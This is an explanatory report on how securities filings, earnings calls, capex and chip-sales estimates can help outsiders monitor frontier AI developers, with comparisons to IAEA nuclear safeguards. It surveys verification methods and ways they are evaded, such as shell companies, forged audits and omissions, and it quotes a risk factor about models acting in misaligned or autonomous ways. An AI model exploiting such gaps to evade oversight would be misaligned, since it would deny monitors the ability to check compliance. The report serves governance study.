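# Corporate disclosures, securities filings and capital spending as sources for monitoring AI development

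## What companies disclose about AI, and how this differs from nuclear monitoring

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, come mostly from a handful of companies that spend money from shareholders and lenders. The law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose how they use this money. Their public records include annual accounts, lists of risks, descriptions of contracts for computing capacity, and statements to analysts. Investors use these records to decide whether to buy shares. Monitors, meaning here anyone outside a company who wants to know what it is building and whether it keeps its promises, can use them too.

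A securities filing is a document that a company must submit to a market regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A prospectus (the SEC's Form S-1) is the registration document that a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, 1,979 trillion operations a second, so a chip with twice that rating counts as two.

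### What a nuclear monitor looks for

The usual model for monitoring a dangerous technology is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), its safeguards department draws on state reports, inspectors' measurements and any other information it can find, including open sources. For each facility, the state submits an itemised list of all nuclear material, with its type, quantity, form and location. Analysts compare the list with measurements from site visits, and a discrepancy suggests loss or diversion.

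The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two tests to AI. Completeness is harder to check because a state can leave a secret enrichment plant out of its declaration, so the monitor has to search for physical traces of it.

Nuclear monitoring already makes some small use of company news. Twice a day, the IAEA's software adds news reports, scientific articles, government publications and commercial announcements to a database of open sources, and tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day, according to Krawec. The agency uses the material to corroborate what states declare and what inspectors find.

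### Builders who need investors

Governments fund nuclear weapons programmes from state budgets, which they can keep secret from the public, whereas AI developers have to raise money from outside investors. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026 and was raising another $26 billion privately from buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and still consumes billions of dollars a month. Few investors provide such sums without seeing accounts, and a company that misstates its accounts risks lawsuits and penalties.

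However, investors' need for accounts doesn't mean the public gets to see them. A private company can show its books to a few dozen funds in confidence, and takes on a general duty to publish them when it sells shares to the public. The positions of the main American developers as of December 2026 are as follows.

| Developer | Company whose SEC filings the public can read | Publicly traded since |
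|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2004, as Google |
| Meta's AI laboratories | Meta | 2012, as Facebook |
| The former xAI | SpaceX | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | Still private |

Of these, only Anthropic files accounts that cover an AI developer and little else. Alphabet's accounts also cover search, YouTube and a cloud business, and SpaceX's also cover rockets and satellites. Both companies include the AI developer's spending in larger totals.

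OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, and it announced this because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). The draft is available to the regulator but not to the public. OpenAI had hoped to list in 2026 and now aims for the first half of 2027, Exame reports.

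Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from people who talk to journalists. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, citing unnamed people. The report also put OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. These figures may well be accurate, but no one at OpenAI has signed a public filing that contains them.

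### How far the contrast holds

Nuclear technology also leaves an investor record, because nuclear firms publish accounts. Cameco, a Canadian uranium miner, and Centrus, an American supplier of enriched uranium, are both listed in New York. Urenco, which runs enrichment plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, publishes annual accounts even though the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities own it.

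In frontier AI, the company that publishes the accounts, or its subsidiary, also builds the systems that a monitor worries about. A state building a secret nuclear bomb, by contrast, does not disclose the project through the accounts of a commercial enrichment company such as Urenco. If a government took over AI development and paid for it from a classified budget, AI monitors would be in the same position as nuclear monitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) plans for something close to this, assuming that governments play a major role in AI development and that the cheaters are well-resourced states.

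An IAEA inspector measures uranium to check a detailed, secret declaration, whereas a financial auditor tests whether a company's coarse, public accounts are right. The auditor of a cloud provider may well confirm that the servers exist and that the company paid the stated amount for them, because both affect the balance sheet. The audit doesn't cover whether those servers spent the year training a new model or answering customers' questions, and no inspector compares the accounts with the computing that took place. Krawec imagines a closer equivalent of the nuclear inventory, a report of all the chips, processors, memory and networking equipment in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low at present because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. Even then, the report would go to that body in confidence.

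Corporate filings also have a weaker standard of completeness than nuclear declarations. A state must list all the nuclear material at a facility, whereas a company only has to disclose information that is legally "material", roughly what a reasonable investor would think important. A training run could be cheap and dangerous but of no interest to shareholders.

### Four things a monitor may want to know

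A company's inputs, activity, capability and compliance with its promises are separate matters, and a document that establishes one may be nearly useless for establishing another. For example, a doubling of spending on data centres is evidence of greater inputs, but it does not show that the company is training a model twice as large.

Inputs are the chips, electricity and money that go into AI. Public records cover inputs best, because companies have to buy chips and electricity from someone. Chips are also easier to count than some other resources. Baker and colleagues find that high-end chips are relatively specialised and have a relatively large physical footprint, whereas datasets and algorithms have a small one. Analysts can also check physical quantities against one another. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If a company's spending implies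 that many chips at a site with only 50 megawatts of supply, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else, or the estimate is wrong.

Records of chip purchases don't show how the owner uses the chips. The same machines can train a new model, run research experiments or serve customers. Income statements often separate research costs from the cost of serving customers, which helps a little, but a research total does not identify a training run. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a monitor with substantial data on hardware use would still find it very difficult to classify the work reliably, even if nobody tried to disguise it.

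Financial accounts are even less useful for judging capability, meaning what a finished model can do. Spending is a poor guide because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Harack and colleagues point out that a developer can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but would struggle to prove that it lacks one. For evidence of capability, a monitor has to turn to system cards, the reports that developers publish on their models' capabilities, tests and safeguards.

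How easily an outsider can check whether a company has kept a promise depends heavily on what it promised. An outsider can at least begin to test a cap on the computing capacity a company may own, such as "We will own no more than a million H100e on 1 January". Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could ask the company to declare what it owns and then look only for undeclared clusters, since the rule applies however the chips are used. A ban on a certain kind of training is much harder to verify, because the verifier then needs to know how much of the capacity goes to training and what happens there. A promise about intentions, such as "we will put safety first", gives an outsider nothing to test. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are solely about beliefs or intent from their study because such claims are not verifiable.

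### What the verification literature expects of open sources

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an international agreement on AI. Most of their lists include public and financial records, usually to supplement other methods.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and lists financial intelligence among the five that a government can use without the suspect's consent. Under this method, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and officials would compare the payments with customs data. The precedent is the American system of suspicious activity reports, in which one bank's report in the early 2010s led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. The most obvious way to evade detection is to buy through a shell company. Scher and Thiergart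 rate financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year and observe that covert AI projects "might leave a substantial money trail". The method requires a state with access to bank records, while a researcher who reads SEC filings sees only what companies publish about themselves.

Harack and colleagues think that methods requiring no cooperation from another state can reveal the "broad shape" of its activities, such as its investment in computing and power, and make it harder to get away with a false or incomplete declaration. But they conclude that these methods alone cannot reliably verify compliance with AI regulation.

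Baker and colleagues are more sceptical of these sources. Their six main layers of verification are security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They place financial audits, information from data centre suppliers and open sources among 15 supplements, which they consider either highly limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention. Forged documents could defeat an audit, for instance, although forgery is riskier when insiders may talk. Another supplement is a common-sense check of companies' claims, which would justify further scrutiny of a major AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

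*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies more on commercial records. It would require owners of AI chips to report them, and authorities would check those reports against several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. International inspectors could examine samples of the sales records. This method depends on the power to demand private records, but public records can be compared in the same way, because what buyers and sellers report should roughly agree.

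Most of this work is about catching a determined state that is cheating on a treaty. An annual report plainly would not do that, but the rankings are not a judgment on company filings in general. Someone who monitors Alphabet or Anthropic usually has an easier task, because the company operates in the open, wants investors to notice its data centres and faces legal trouble if it lies about them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It suggests that open sources might be effective against rule-breakers who do not hide, and proposes using financial and human intelligence to look for chip rentals or hiring by high-risk targets. It also warns that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since it needs relatively few chips. The same problem arises with listed companies, whose accounts may not reveal a small research project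 even though a $10 billion data centre would be hard to leave out.

Krawec makes the most direct case for using the public record, proposing a public AI database modelled on the IAEA's. It would gather corporate disclosures, model releases, research papers, patent filings and shipping information, tagged by company, model and hardware. She concedes that coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete" but rates the idea as highly feasible, largely because neither states nor developers would have to consent. Outsiders have done comparable work in the nuclear field. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-state group that used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

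## Choosing the documents: what each must contain and who answers for errors

A monitor building a public database like the one Krawec proposes would start with EDGAR, the SEC's free online archive. A search for a company's name brings up its filings, labelled by form type, and a full-text search finds any phrase in filings since 2001. To compare many companies at once, the monitor could use the web tool released with *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), which pulls out every sentence containing a chosen keyword and exports the results to a spreadsheet.

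Publication on EDGAR doesn't mean that the SEC has checked the facts. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff read filings and ask questions, but the company, its auditor and, when it sells shares, its banks are responsible for getting the facts right, and investors can sue all of them.

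### Annual, quarterly and current reports

The annual report, Form 10-K, is the most complete regular account of a listed American company. Large, established companies must file it within 60 days of the end of their financial year, and newly listed ones within 90. Every 10-K has the same numbered items, so a reader can go straight to the relevant part.

| Item of the 10-K | What the company must put there | What a monitor can learn |
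|---|---|---|
| 1, Business | Main products, operations and markets | Which chips and cloud providers the company depends on |
| 1A, Risk factors | The most significant risks to the company or its shares | Shortages of chips or power, and known model failures |
| 7, Management's discussion | Reasons for changes in results, known trends, and major needs for cash | Planned spending and how the company will pay for it |
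| 8, Financial statements | Audited accounts with notes | Capex, leases, purchase commitments and large customers |
| 15, Exhibits | Material contracts, among other documents | Terms of supply, minus whatever the company may redact |

The notes to the accounts deserve the most time. In the note on customer concentration, a company must disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, although it can withhold the customer's name. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none passed 10%.

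Quarterly reports, on Form 10-Q, cover the first three quarters of the year and come out 40 or 45 days after each quarter ends. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposed rule, lists their current contents, which include financial statements with notes, management's discussion, legal proceedings and material changes in risk factors. A company only has to update the risk factors that have changed, so a reader also needs the last 10-K. Companies attach machine-readable tags to their figures, so a monitor can download several years of capex for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

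Anthropic has not yet filed a 10-K or a 10-Q. Its S-1 lists it as a "non-accelerated filer", the usual status of a newly public company, so its first 10-K is due by 31 March 2027 and its first 10-Q by mid-May.

Between regular reports, a company must file a current report, Form 8-K, within four business days of certain events, including a major contract outside the ordinary course of business (Item 1.01), a large new debt (Item 2.03) and the departure of a top executive (Item 5.02). Item 1.05 covers cyberattacks that the company judges material, which could well include the theft of a valuable model.

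Buying computing capacity is ordinary business for an AI developer, so a company can argue that a cloud contract worth billions falls within the "ordinary course" and doesn't require an 8-K. The rule for exhibits is similar, except that a company must attach even an ordinary-course contract if the company's business substantially depends on that contract. A monitor who finds no contract on EDGAR therefore can't conclude that none exists.

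### The prospectus, its drafts and the SEC's letters

A prospectus contains most of what a 10-K does. It also covers several years of accounts, how the company plans to spend the money it raises, and who controls the company. For a newly listed developer, it is by far the most informative document available.

It also comes in several versions. Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, with no number of shares and no price. A company must make its drafts public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, and EDGAR then lists the drafts as DRS. Later amendments appear as S-1/A, and the final prospectus, which includes the price, usually appears as 424B4.

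National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public S-1 of 26 October. Reporters had to add up the commitments from other parts of the document and got very different totals. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, citing Fortune, gave between $542 billion and $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gave roughly $800 billion.

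The company filled in the table on 2 November, and its own total was $895.4 billion. Eight days later, another amendment raised the figure to $900.9 billion, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. Anews was still using the older number on 19 November. Most of the jump from $567 billion to $900.9 billion in a fortnight probably comes from the company completing a form and from reporters counting different things, rather than from new contracts. Anyone who records a figure from a prospectus should also record the date of the version.

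The SEC's questions to the company also become public. Staff may ask the company to clarify an accounting policy, support a claim about its business or say more about its contracts. EDGAR labels the staff's letters UPLOAD and the company's answers CORRESP, and the SEC releases both no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes a review. Anthropic's letters could therefore appear from about mid-December 2026. These letters are useful because a company sometimes explains in them what it left vague in the filing.

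### Earnings calls and press releases

A few weeks after each quarter, executives present the results to analysts on a call and answer their questions. A company often first gives its capex forecast for the coming year on one of these calls. The SEC doesn't require a transcript, so a monitor has to rely on the recording on the company's website or on a commercial transcript, which may contain mistakes.

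Companies file the press release with their quarterly results on EDGAR as an exhibit to an 8-K, usually numbered 99.1. Other announcements may appear only on a company's website, but they are still worth collecting because they sometimes include physical quantities that the company's filings omit. Tom's Hardware notes that the S-1 lists the types of chips Anthropic uses but gives no figure in gigawatts and no split between chip types.

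### Finding capex, leases and commitments in one filing

Suppose a monitor opens Anthropic's amended S-1 of 10 November and wants to know how much computing capacity the company is paying for. The relevant numbers are in three places.

Capex is in the cash flow statement, under investing activities, on a line usually called "purchases of property and equipment". The line shows cash paid during the period. It leaves out the computing that Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, since those companies buy the machines and record the capex themselves. It also leaves out equipment obtained through a finance lease, a long lease that works much like a purchase on credit. Those leases appear among the non-cash items below the cash flow statement.

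Companies disclose leases that have not yet begun in the lease note to their accounts, and a search for "not yet commenced" usually finds the passage. For accounting purposes, a lease begins when the supplier makes the asset available. The liability goes onto the balance sheet only then, so a company can owe tens of billions for unfinished data centres without the balance sheet showing it. According to UA.News, Anthropic began signing leases and purchase commitments for a new data centre programme around 30 September 2026, and the payments on a five-year lease come to $125.2 billion before interest. The accounts in the October S-1 ended in June, so a reader of that version would look for such a deal in the note on "subsequent events", which covers what happened after the accounts closed.

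Companies disclose purchase commitments in the note on commitments and contingencies, and again in the liquidity section of management's discussion. The SEC stopped requiring a table of them in 2021, so some companies describe them only in a paragraph. Anthropic's table combines purchase commitments with leases, so adding the $125.2 billion to the $900.9 billion would count the same money twice.

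Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion, or about 8%, falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. A monitor who wants to estimate capacity in 2027 should start with that figure rather than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, which leaves $449.3 billion for the 15 years that follow. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic left agreements for another $150 billion to $175 billion out of the table because they don't commit it to a fixed dollar amount.

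None of these 2026 figures has been fully audited. The audited accounts in the prospectus stop at the end of 2025, and the first audited figures for 2026 will appear in the 10-K.

### What counts as material

The Supreme Court set the legal test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders needed to know before voting on a merger. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In other words, it must significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court did not extend the test to every fact that might interest someone, because it feared that companies would bury shareholders in trivia.

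*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same test to securities fraud and dealt with events that may never happen. The company, Basic, had denied being in merger talks when it was. The Court held that whether such an event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. By this reasoning, a small chance that a regulator will shut down a developer's main product can be material.

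The case closest to AI safety is *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx, which got about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy, didn't disclose reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court refused to set a numerical threshold, since investors might care about a few reports of harm if they threatened the company's leading product. An AI developer likewise can't treat an incident as immaterial just because it was rare or cost little.

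However, the injuries to Matrixx's users mattered in that case because they endangered its sales. Congress wrote the securities laws to protect people who buy securities, so harm to anyone else is relevant when it threatens to cost the company money, through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. A $100 million experiment on a dangerous capability would amount to 0.6% of the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, and it might never affect sales.

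Many safety risks do pass the test. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and the first concerns models that act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* found a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company still played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Either way, a monitor learns little from these warnings about what the company is doing now, because they describe what might happen.

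A filing can omit even a material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over omissions that make a statement misleading. A company that never mentions its training runs is therefore safer from such suits than one that describes some of them and hides the rest.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of its shareholders. Delaware law also requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. That report could be useful to a monitor, but the company's legal form does not change the materiality test for SEC filings.

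The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to investors to be the only standard for disclosure, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). SEC staff are reviewing the rules for the non-financial parts of filings line by line, which could shrink the public record.

### Who answers for a false statement

The strictest rules apply to the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material error or left out something it had to include. They don't need to show that anyone lied, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, and so can auditors, for the accounts they audited. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led Anthropic's offering, therefore had their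 own reason to check the company's figures.

Damages under Section 11 can't exceed the total public offering price of the shares, about $81 billion in Anthropic's case. Courts judge the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect, so a statement about computing capacity that was true in November 2026 but wrong by the following summer doesn't violate Section 11. Claims expire after three years at most.

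Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, covers any false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, whether in a 10-K, on a call or on social media. It also applies to private companies, so OpenAI can't lawfully deceive the funds that buy its shares. But an investor who sues has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, and that the falsehood caused a financial loss.

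Investors must show a loss to win a private lawsuit, which limits how much a monitor can rely on these suits. If a developer secretly broke a promise to pause training and released a better model, its shares might rise, and its investors would have no loss to sue over until the truth came out and the price fell. The SEC can bring a case without showing that anyone lost money, but it must still show that the falsehood was material.

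Since 1995, a safe harbour has shielded companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the company labels them as such and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, the investor has to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't apply to SEC enforcement or to statements in the financial accounts. It also doesn't cover initial public offerings, so the spending projections in Anthropic's prospectus fall outside it. Courts can still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings, but this older defence is less certain. Once Anthropic holds regular earnings calls, its spoken forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour.

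The chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify each 10-K and 10-Q. They can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false report.

The table ranks the main kinds of statement, starting with the one that exposes a company most.

| Statement | Outside check before publication | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts | An auditor tests the evidence and gives an opinion | Rule 10b-5 and executives' certificates |
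| Quarterly figures in a 10-Q | An auditor reviews them but gives no opinion | Rule 10b-5 and executives' certificates |
| Unaudited text in a 10-K or 10-Q | At most, an auditor reads it for conflicts with the accounts | Rule 10b-5 and executives' certificates |
| Results press release | None required | Rule 10b-5 |
| Spoken forecasts | None | Rule 10b-5, weakened by the safe harbour |

The first two rows differ a good deal in practice. In an audit, the accountant gathers enough evidence to say whether the accounts are fair. The SEC explains that a review is meant only to let the accountant report any material changes the figures need. A review consists mostly of questions to management and comparisons between periods, so a mistake in a quarterly figure for leases could easily go unnoticed until the annual audit.

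Anything in the table ranks higher if it also appears in a prospectus, because Section 11 then applies. This matters most for the text, such as Anthropic's description of its plans. No auditor gives an opinion on that description, but the company is strictly liable for any material misstatement of fact in it.

Anthropic's plans for slowing down show why the ranking matters. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company would pace the training of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". thezvi read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. To sue over the post, an investor would have to show that Amodei didn't mean it, and a court might well find it too vague to rely on. Where the post and the S-1 conflict, the S-1 is better evidence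 of the company's plans.

### Will quarterly reports last?

As of December 2026, American companies still had to report every quarter. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let them file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three 10-Qs, and it took comments until 6 July. On 23 November A&O Shearman still described the change as a proposal and expected final rules in early 2027.

From 1955 to 1970, US companies filed half-yearly reports that had little more than an income statement. The SEC's proposed form would be much fuller. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), it would cover six months, with the same kinds of information and the same deadline as a 10-Q.

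The main drawback for a monitor would be delay. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* gives the example of a company that chooses the new system in March 2027 and then files a single interim report in August. If that company signed a large cloud contract on 1 July 2027, the commitment would appear under the current rules in the third-quarter 10-Q, by mid-November. Under the new system, it could stay out of the regular reports until the 10-K, which a newly listed company can file as late as 30 March 2028. The wait would then double from four and a half months to nine.

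Short bursts of activity would also be harder to see in half-yearly accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the short-term compute turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss in the third. Half-yearly figures would combine the third quarter with the fourth, so an outsider couldn't tell a three-month surge from a steady increase.

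Companies could still publish results for the missing quarters in a press release, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* points out. But a press release needs neither certification nor an auditor's review, and it usually leaves out the notes on leases and purchase commitments, which a monitor needs most.

Most large companies will probably keep reporting quarterly, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, because investors are used to it and loan agreements often require it. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, has its own rule on quarterly information but may change it to match the SEC's. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute and two other professional bodies oppose the proposal because it would widen gaps in information.

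A second proposal could affect Anthropic and SpaceX more directly. A large company's auditor currently has to start vouching for its internal financial controls from its second annual report. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* explains that the SEC wants to exempt every company from this requirement for its first 60 months on the market, whatever its size. The exemption would last until June 2031 for SpaceX and November 2031 for Anthropic. Both would still need a full audit of their annual accounts, but no outsider would have to vouch for the systems that produce their quarterly figures.

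## Estimating the world's AI chips from chip makers' revenue

Chip makers have to report their revenue, but few publish how many AI chips they sold, so outsiders have to estimate the number from revenue. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI (a research institute that tracks trends in AI), does this for six chip designers, of which Nvidia is by far the largest.

### Dividing revenue by price

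Nvidia is also the easiest case, because it gives the most detail. Epoch AI takes five steps:

1. Start with the data-centre revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, which leaves out chips for gaming and cars.
2. Subtract networking (the cables and switches that connect chips), then take another 1% to 4% off the rest for software and cloud services.
3. Divide what remains among chip models, using executives' comments about how each model is selling.
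4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated price to get a number of chips.
5. Convert each number of chips to H100e, using the model's rated speed.

The quarter that ended on 26 October 2025 makes a good example, because Epoch AI has published its assumptions up to that point. Nvidia reported total revenue of $57.0 billion, of which about $51.2 billion came from data centres. Subtracting $8.2 billion for networking leaves $43 billion, and subtracting another $1 billion for software and cloud services leaves $42 billion for hardware.

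Nvidia was then selling two generations of chips, Hopper (the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell (the B200 and B300). Hopper brought in about $2 billion that quarter, according to a summary of the earnings call by the software company VectorShift. The other $40 billion must be mostly Blackwell, and Nvidia said the B300 made up about two thirds of Blackwell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100e. The prices in the table are roughly the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

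| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $26,000 | 77,000 | 0.08 million |
| B200 | $13.3 billion | $37,000 | 360,000 | 0.91 million |
| B300 | $26.7 billion | $43,000 | 620,000 | 1.57 million |
| Total | $42.0 billion | | 1.06 million | 2.56 million |

The bottom of each price range would give 2.9 million H100e, and the top would give 2.2 million.

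Only the starting revenue figures come from a filing, an 8-K containing Nvidia's press release and a commentary by its chief financial officer (Nvidia, 2025). The split between chip models comes from rounded figures that executives gave analysts. The prices and the $1 billion for software and cloud services are guesses.

Prices are hard to determine because large buyers negotiate their own. HSBC estimated that a rack of 72 B200s costs $2.6 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million. These estimates imply $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but some of that pays for networking equipment that Nvidia counts separately. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 and calls its widening of the range "somewhat unprincipled".

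Mistakes in dividing revenue among chip models also affect the estimate, because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. At the prices in the table, a billion dollars buys about 38,000 H100e of Hopper chips or 59,000 H100e of B300s.

In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method when he said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the usual count, one per package, would be 3 million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, perhaps because the model assumed prices that were too high or assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

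The same calculation is harder for the latest quarter. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Nearly $20 billion came from a new generation of chips, Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so the estimate needs a separate price and speed rating for Rubin. Nvidia also plans to revise its prices in the financial year that starts in early 2027. If prices rise, a monitor who keeps using the old ones will overestimate the number of chips sold.

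Nvidia's "Compute & Networking" segment, which had revenue of $106 billion in that quarter, includes networking equipment as well as chips. Dividing that revenue by chip prices would therefore overestimate the number of chips sold.

### Chips that their designers don't sell

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has mostly put them in its own data centres. It records them as capex and has had no chip sales to report. But it buys the chips through Broadcom, an American chip company that handles part of the design and the manufacturing orders, and Broadcom reports revenue.

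Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up around 65% of this, or $13 billion, and networking made up the rest. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the chip revenue to Google. Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Epoch AI could therefore subtract Meta's purchases directly in its estimate for that year.

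Nobody publishes the price of a TPU either, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. The newest TPU in the estimate, the v7, costs about $5,000 to make. With a gross margin of 60%, the price is $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. A 50% margin would give $10,000 and a 65% margin about $14,300, so the assumed margin can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

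Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house and rents them out through its cloud business. In January 2026 Epoch AI used data centres and analysts' reports to estimate that 2.5 million Trainium2 chips existed. A month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. The estimate was about 1.8 times too high, which is a good reason to distrust estimates based on neither revenue nor a company's own count.

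AMD sells its AI chips to others, but it reports the revenue from them together with revenue from ordinary server processors. The best evidence for 2024 was its statement that AI chips had brought in more than $5 billion of its $12.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

Estimates for Huawei rely on analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

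Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer listed in Shanghai, is more open than any of these companies. Its 2025 annual report gives the exact number of units it sold, 117,436. After excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips, or only about 29,000 H100e.

### Checking the count against suppliers

Epoch AI uses a second dataset, on chip components, to test whether the world's factories could have made as many chips as estimated. It covers three things that every leading AI chip needs: silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

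The supply figures start from suppliers' reports where possible. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reports its wafer revenue by manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometre process. At an estimated $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. For memory, Epoch AI uses statements from SK Hynix and Micron, two of the main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so that figure comes from industry analysts.

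Epoch AI then works out how much of each component its estimated chips would have used. In 2025, the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon needed about 90% of the world's HBM, 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging and 10% of its advanced wafers. The memory and packaging figures are a useful check on overcounting, because chip counts 30% higher would have required more of both than existed. The wafer figure is almost no help, because the count could be several times too high without exceeding TSMC's supply.

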